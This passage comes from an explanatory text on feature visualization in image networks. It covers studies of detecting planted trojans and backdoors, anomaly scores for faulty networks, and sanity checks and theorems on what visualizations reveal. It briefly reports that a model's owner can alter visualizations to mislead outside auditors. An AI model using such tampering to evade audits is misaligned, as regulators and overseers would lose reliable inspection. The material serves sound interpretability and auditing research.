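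Pictures of hidden units did worse than pictures of the output class. Casper and colleagues chose the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most raised the score for the wrong label, and visualized each one. They suspect that several units together represent a trigger, and that many of the ten pictures showed something irrelevant. This result counts against inspecting a few units individually, but we can't infer from it how the directions found by a sparse autoencoder would have done.

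Activation maximization is also a poor match for this task. The output for "bullfrog" responds to both frogs and the emoji, so maximizing it may well produce an image of a frog. Two researchers who used a similar method in a later competition found that maximizing the output tended to produce features the network had learned normally, which obscured the trojans. Some of the adversarial methods avoid this by penalizing patches that resemble the target class.

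*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that contest, which used the same trojans. One entry beat the 49% record with an improved adversarial method. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

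These results are impressive, since the secret triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of photographs. However, both entries that found all four compared the faulty network with a clean one. One of them, a version of TCAV that takes a concept's name instead of example pictures, ranked concepts by how much more they mattered to the faulty network than to the clean one. An engineer whose network has developed a fault in ordinary training usually has no clean copy. The entrants also knew that each trigger existed and which wrong label it caused, but they still had trouble finding the style triggers.

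### Telling an abnormal network from a normal one

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether the pictures for a faulty network look unusual, which is less demanding than asking them to explain the fault. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet50s with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training.

For one photograph, let z be the picture from the network under test and z_1, ..., z_12 the pictures from the normal networks. The anomaly score is

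A = (average distance from z to the z_i) / (average distance between two of the z_i)

The score A is the average distance from the tested network's picture, z, to the normal networks' pictures, divided by the average distance between the normal pictures. If those distances are 0.6 and 0.4, A is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt measured the distances with an image-comparison network, averaged the score over 50 photographs, and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than all 12 normal networks.

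They tested four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualization, the caricature. A caricature is made like a picture in an activation grid, but from a layer's activations for the whole photograph. The table shows how many networks each method detected. The "stark" group contains networks trained on noisy, adversarial or restyled images. Most of these networks lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

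| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Misleading cue (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did best on networks whose faults an accuracy test would mostly have caught. However, caricatures also detected all six backdoors (also called trojans), which an accuracy test would barely have revealed. No method detected the networks trained without one of the classes, such as backpacks. Those networks got every photograph of the missing class wrong, so checking the accuracy for each class would have exposed the fault.

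The caricatures may be accurate despite that failure. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes the features a network learns, because classes share most of them. If the hidden layers are nearly normal, an accurate picture of them should look normal too.

They also tested whether the score was higher for photographs on which a network misbehaves. For backdoors, the attribution methods ranked a photograph with the trigger above one without it at least 94% of the time. Caricatures did so between 37% and 93% of the time, depending on the layer and the network. Across all methods and faults, 54% of the results fell between 40% and 60%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

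Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the tests easy, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data. However, a person might notice a telling detail that hardly affects the measured distance.

### Automated readers

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A model that could interpret the visualizations would make it practical to test every unit, and could also search for faults without human help.

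The first attempts to have models interpret visualizations were not very successful. Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, which did worse than people. They also used one model to caption sets of adversarial patches and ChatGPT to summarize the captions. This worked when the patches all showed cats or children, but mostly failed when they shared only a colour pattern. These models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better.

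Automated reading of sparse autoencoder features is already routine. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two dominant systems. Like the test by Chiaburu and colleagues, both score an explanation by how well it predicts a feature's activations. OpenAI introduced the first in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate the activations. EleutherAI, a research group, later made the scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open models and a different prediction task.

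A good score may not mean that the explanation is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines public evaluation data and describes structural shortcuts that can inflate scores, and ways to remove them. Automatic measures therefore need checking against human judgement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) did this with user studies that compared people's perceptions with computed measures of how clear a unit's example images are and how many distinct things they show.

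### Are the tests fair to visualization?

Most participants in these studies were crowd workers, and experts might do better. Borowski and colleagues compared people who knew convolutional networks with people who didn't, and found no significant difference. The two lead researchers also took the test with covered photographs, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. General expertise seems to matter little for reading a single picture. It may matter more for choosing the next experiment, which the tests with crowd workers didn't allow. The competition entrants could choose their own methods, and four of the five entries found at least three of the secret triggers.

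Planted faults may also be unlike natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But some may be easier. A picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached looks wrong to anyone who knows what a dumbbell is, but nothing about a cicada would make anyone think of a fork. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how far a tool's failure on their benchmark counts against it.

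The objection that the tasks are too narrow is more convincing, because most of them show a picture without the other information an engineer would normally use, such as the network's weights. The tests also concentrate on activation maximization and attribution, and hardly cover the simpler displays that led to repairs whose effects were measured, such as the maps of activation lengths in DINOv2.

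None of these studies measured debugging utility as *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it. Measuring it would require giving engineers the same faulty networks with and without visualizations and counting how many they repair.

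## When does a visualization mislead?

A visualization misleads if it gives people a wrong idea of how a unit behaves on the inputs the network has to process. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) calls a method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on relevant test images. It shows that a model's owner can change the model's visualizations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images, so it advises outside auditors such as regulators not to rely on them. Visualizations can also mislead in networks that nobody has tampered with, which are the kind most engineers work with.

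### Do pictures activate the same units as photographs?

If a picture shows what makes a unit respond to photographs, it should activate the earlier layers much as those photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a sanity check and applied it to the output units of InceptionV1, because each stands for a known class. They made ten pictures for each of ten classes with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, and compared them with photographs of the same class that the network had labelled correctly.

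At each layer, they measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of activations. The lists (5, 2, 0) and (9, 3, 1) have a correlation of 1, because both rank the three units in the same order. The lists (5, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 5) have a correlation of −1. To make the results comparable between layers, they put them on a common scale:

score = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

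Here r_picture is the average correlation between a class's pictures and its photographs, r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. If r_picture were 0.23, r_same 0.5 and r_different 0.2, the score would be (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or 0.1.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers. In those layers, a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The score rose in the last third, but some of this rise is expected because the search directly maximizes an activation in the last layer. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

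Different textures in the early layers wouldn't matter much, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its fine detail. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Not every unusual image fails this check. The comparison was repeated on two further collections of photographs, one of new examples of the ImageNet classes and one of objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So the visualizations are either more unusual than these photographs or unusual in a different way.

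Some of the mismatch may also come from the layout of the pictures. The check compares a layer's values position by position, so a picture that repeats eyes and ears all over would match a photograph of a single dog poorly, even if the same detectors responded to both. Comparing the average activation of each channel would help separate the two explanations. The check also covered only the output units of one network, so the results may differ for other units or networks.

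A picture that fails the check can still lead to a correct idea. The pictures that led to the correct prediction about the whale and the baseball also came from InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a picture is right, either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it activates the network much as the photographs do, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

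### Do newer methods pass?

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to its own method, which starts from a photograph x_0 instead of noise. The search looks for an image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_0)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation and Φ(x) the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the new image close to the photograph as the network represents it.

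Averaged over all layers, conventional pictures again scored badly. The altered photographs matched real photographs of the class more closely than the real ones matched one another. But the search starts from a photograph and penalizes any departure from its activations, which partly explains their high score. A moderate λ gave the best results. A very large one kept the early layers natural but lowered the scores in later layers.

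It is unclear whether several methods from 2025 and 2026 would pass the sanity check. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, mainly by checking whether networks and people recognized its images. For five dog breeds, they also plotted the activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50. VITAL's images were in the middle of each breed's photographs, while the Fourier images were all at a single point far from the photographs. This plot covers only one late layer, and the older pictures did best in late layers in the sanity check. VITAL would probably score well in earlier layers too, but its search is designed to match those activations.

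Zhou and colleagues judged EnergyDPS, their diffusion method, by the activations it reached, the quality of its images and raters' opinions. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended activation maximization to the image generator Stable Diffusion and judged the results by eye, because they know of no accepted measure. None of these criteria shows whether a network processes a generated image along the same path as a photograph.

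*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports distances in the intermediate layers, on which MACO did better than the Fourier images. These distances are closer to the check, but they don't show whether MACO's picture of a cat is closer to photographs of cats than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Better pictures can't solve the whole problem, because even a perfect one shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose a network's input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and three units compute x, x⁹ and 1 − (1 − x)⁹. All three activations are highest at x = 1, so the units would have the same picture even though they respond differently to most other inputs.

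| Input | x | x⁹ | 1 − (1 − x)⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activation maximization finds the same input, 1, for all three units, and a search for the lowest activation finds 0. But at an input of 0.7, the first unit's activation is 0.70 and the second's is 0.04. An engineer who knows only the extremes and has to predict the activation at an input of 0.5 can do no better than guess 0.5. That guess is off by almost 0.5 for the second and third units, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

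Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same is true of most kinds of function. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an input x whose d numbers all lie between 0 and 1. Its lowest value m occurs at x_min and its highest value M at x_max. A perfect pair of visualizations would provide

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, m, M)

Let D be any rule for turning these four items into a prediction of f at every input. For every D and every f, there is another function g of the same kind with Φ(g) = Φ(f) and

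max_x |g(x) − D(Φ(g))(x)| ≥ (M − m)/2

Some unit has exactly the same pictures, and the rule's prediction for it is wrong on some input by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint, (m + M)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. The pictures therefore can't guarantee a better prediction than m and M alone.

A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting whether an activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows what the extremes can guarantee, depending on what the engineer already knows about the unit.

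| Known about the unit | Predict its activation, even roughly? | Predict which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It always rises, or always falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
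| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the unavoidable error in the theorem is a quarter of the range instead of half. The result for weighted sums of several inputs is more surprising. Consider two units with two inputs:

f(x) = 0.9·x_1 − 0.1·x_2 + 0.1

g(x) = 0.1·x_1 − 0.9·x_2 + 0.9

Both f and g are lowest at (0, 1), where they give 0, and highest at (1, 0), where they give 1. At (1, 1), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

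If the search limits the input's length instead of each number separately, the best input for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights, as it was for the unit 3x_1 + 4x_2. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the input could make such units predictable. But units deep in a network aren't weighted sums of the pixels, so this doesn't make their pictures reliable.

### How often does the worst case occur?

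The theorem proves that a troublesome function g exists for every f. It doesn't show that training often produces such functions, and trained units may cause far fewer problems. Geirhos and colleagues leave this open, because answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. But they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

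In the user studies, optimized images did help people pick out strongly activating photographs, which suggests that real units are usually easier to interpret than the worst case. This is consistent with the theorem, because one person's way of interpreting images can work for many of the units in a network. But the person cannot know in advance which units those are.

That help almost disappeared when the photographs were slightly less extreme, as one would expect if units often respond most strongly to the same things but differ in their weaker responses.

 

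Early evidence suggests that a unit is easier to read when the gradient changes direction less sharply during the first steps of the search. Geirhos and colleagues measured this change for 84 units of InceptionV1 and found a correlation of −0.36 with how well people had understood each unit in an earlier study. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation (0.02), so they call the finding preliminary.

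Photographs that strongly activate a unit have the same limitation as optimized images. They pass the sanity check automatically because they are natural images, but two units can have the same top ten photographs and respond quite differently to the rest.

### Details that come from the tool

A learned prior can add details of its own to a visualization, and the effect can be large. Zhou and colleagues generated images that activated one autoencoder feature, and varied how strongly they also rewarded the images for matching a text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images' content changed markedly as this reward grew. A high activation therefore doesn't prove that what a person sees in the image comes from the feature.

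Reference photographs can have a similar effect. When Görgün and colleagues used VITAL to visualize the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed both the stem and the cap. After they weighted the activations by their effect on the class score, mainly the cap remained. The first picture is easier to recognize as a mushroom, but it wrongly suggests that the network needs the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between making a picture easy to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network.

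The search can also push a unit far outside its normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski raised one channel of Stable Diffusion from its normal range of 3 to 5 up to 14.3, and the resulting pictures mixed fur with parts of various animals. A search can also activate a unit too weakly. For 90 hidden units of a ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues found that a Fourier image activated its unit more strongly than a photograph from the unit's top 50 only 31% of the time, compared with 56% for VITAL. Recording each picture's activation next to the unit's usual range would reveal both problems with almost no extra work.

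### Mistakes in choosing and reading pictures

People also choose which pictures to publish. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by which pictures looked better, and for each feature they reported the better of two versions, with and without added noise. Stronger constraints changed one feature's picture from a muddy texture to a clean cable. The cable matched the feature's dataset examples, which is reassuring, but a researcher who expects a cable may well stop adjusting the settings when one appears.

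Even critics of the method have to choose when to stop a search. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped after anywhere from 6 to 512 steps, depending on what looked best, and they note that there is no principled way to decide. They also quote a warning by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that the hand-picked units in publications may be exceptions. A reader who sees only those units can't tell whether pictures of the others in the layer are as clear.

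A single picture may show only one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to. *Feature Accentuation* tested a related problem with photographs that strongly activated a unit but that the network represented quite differently from the unit's top photographs. Participants saw an explanation of one such photograph, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated the unit strongly. They were right 50% of the time without an explanation, 56% with the unit's top photographs and 58% with an altered version of the original photograph. Neither explanation helped much, so a unit's top photographs may be a poor guide when it responds to something unusual.

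Readers can also mistake features added by the search for ones the network detected in the original image. When the same researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the score for "school bus", parts of a bus appeared, even though the original photograph had strongly lowered that score. Someone who saw only the altered image might think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers suggest showing the changes only where an attribution map, scaled against maps of many other images, indicates evidence for the class.

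### How to check a picture

Suppose an engineer's picture of channel 11 in a network for X-rays looks like a hospital tag. The engineer should first look at X-rays from across the channel's range of activation, such as a few from each of ten levels. If tags produce the channel's strongest activations but the edge of the film produces moderate ones, "tag detector" describes only its strongest activations. In the example with one input, a single measurement at 0.7 is enough to tell the three units apart. The engineer should also make several pictures from different random starts, with settings fixed in advance, and keep the ones that show nothing recognizable.

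These X-rays can't show whether the tag itself or something that usually accompanies it activates the channel. Researchers can distinguish the two by pasting the tag into other X-rays and covering it where it already appears.

The engineer then needs to switch the channel off to find out whether the network uses it. If it does, the diagnosis should change more often for X-rays with a tag than for those without one, and more often than it does after changes of the same size along random directions. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the channel may still detect tags, because another part of the network can carry the same information.

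The most demanding check is to write down a prediction and test it on inputs that weren't used to form the idea, such as X-rays from another hospital. This helps keep engineers from seeing what they hope to see, because they have to say beforehand what would count as a failure. To test a unit that seems to detect cows, they could use images of a cow on a beach and a field with no cows.

Optimized images are useful here for generating predictions. One autoencoder feature that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied was active for images with no object or texture in common. The optimized pictures showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, which suggested that the feature responds to a diagonal composition. Mirroring the images that activated the feature would be a simple test, since it reverses the diagonal but keeps the same objects. If the feature responds to that diagonal,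 its activation should drop.
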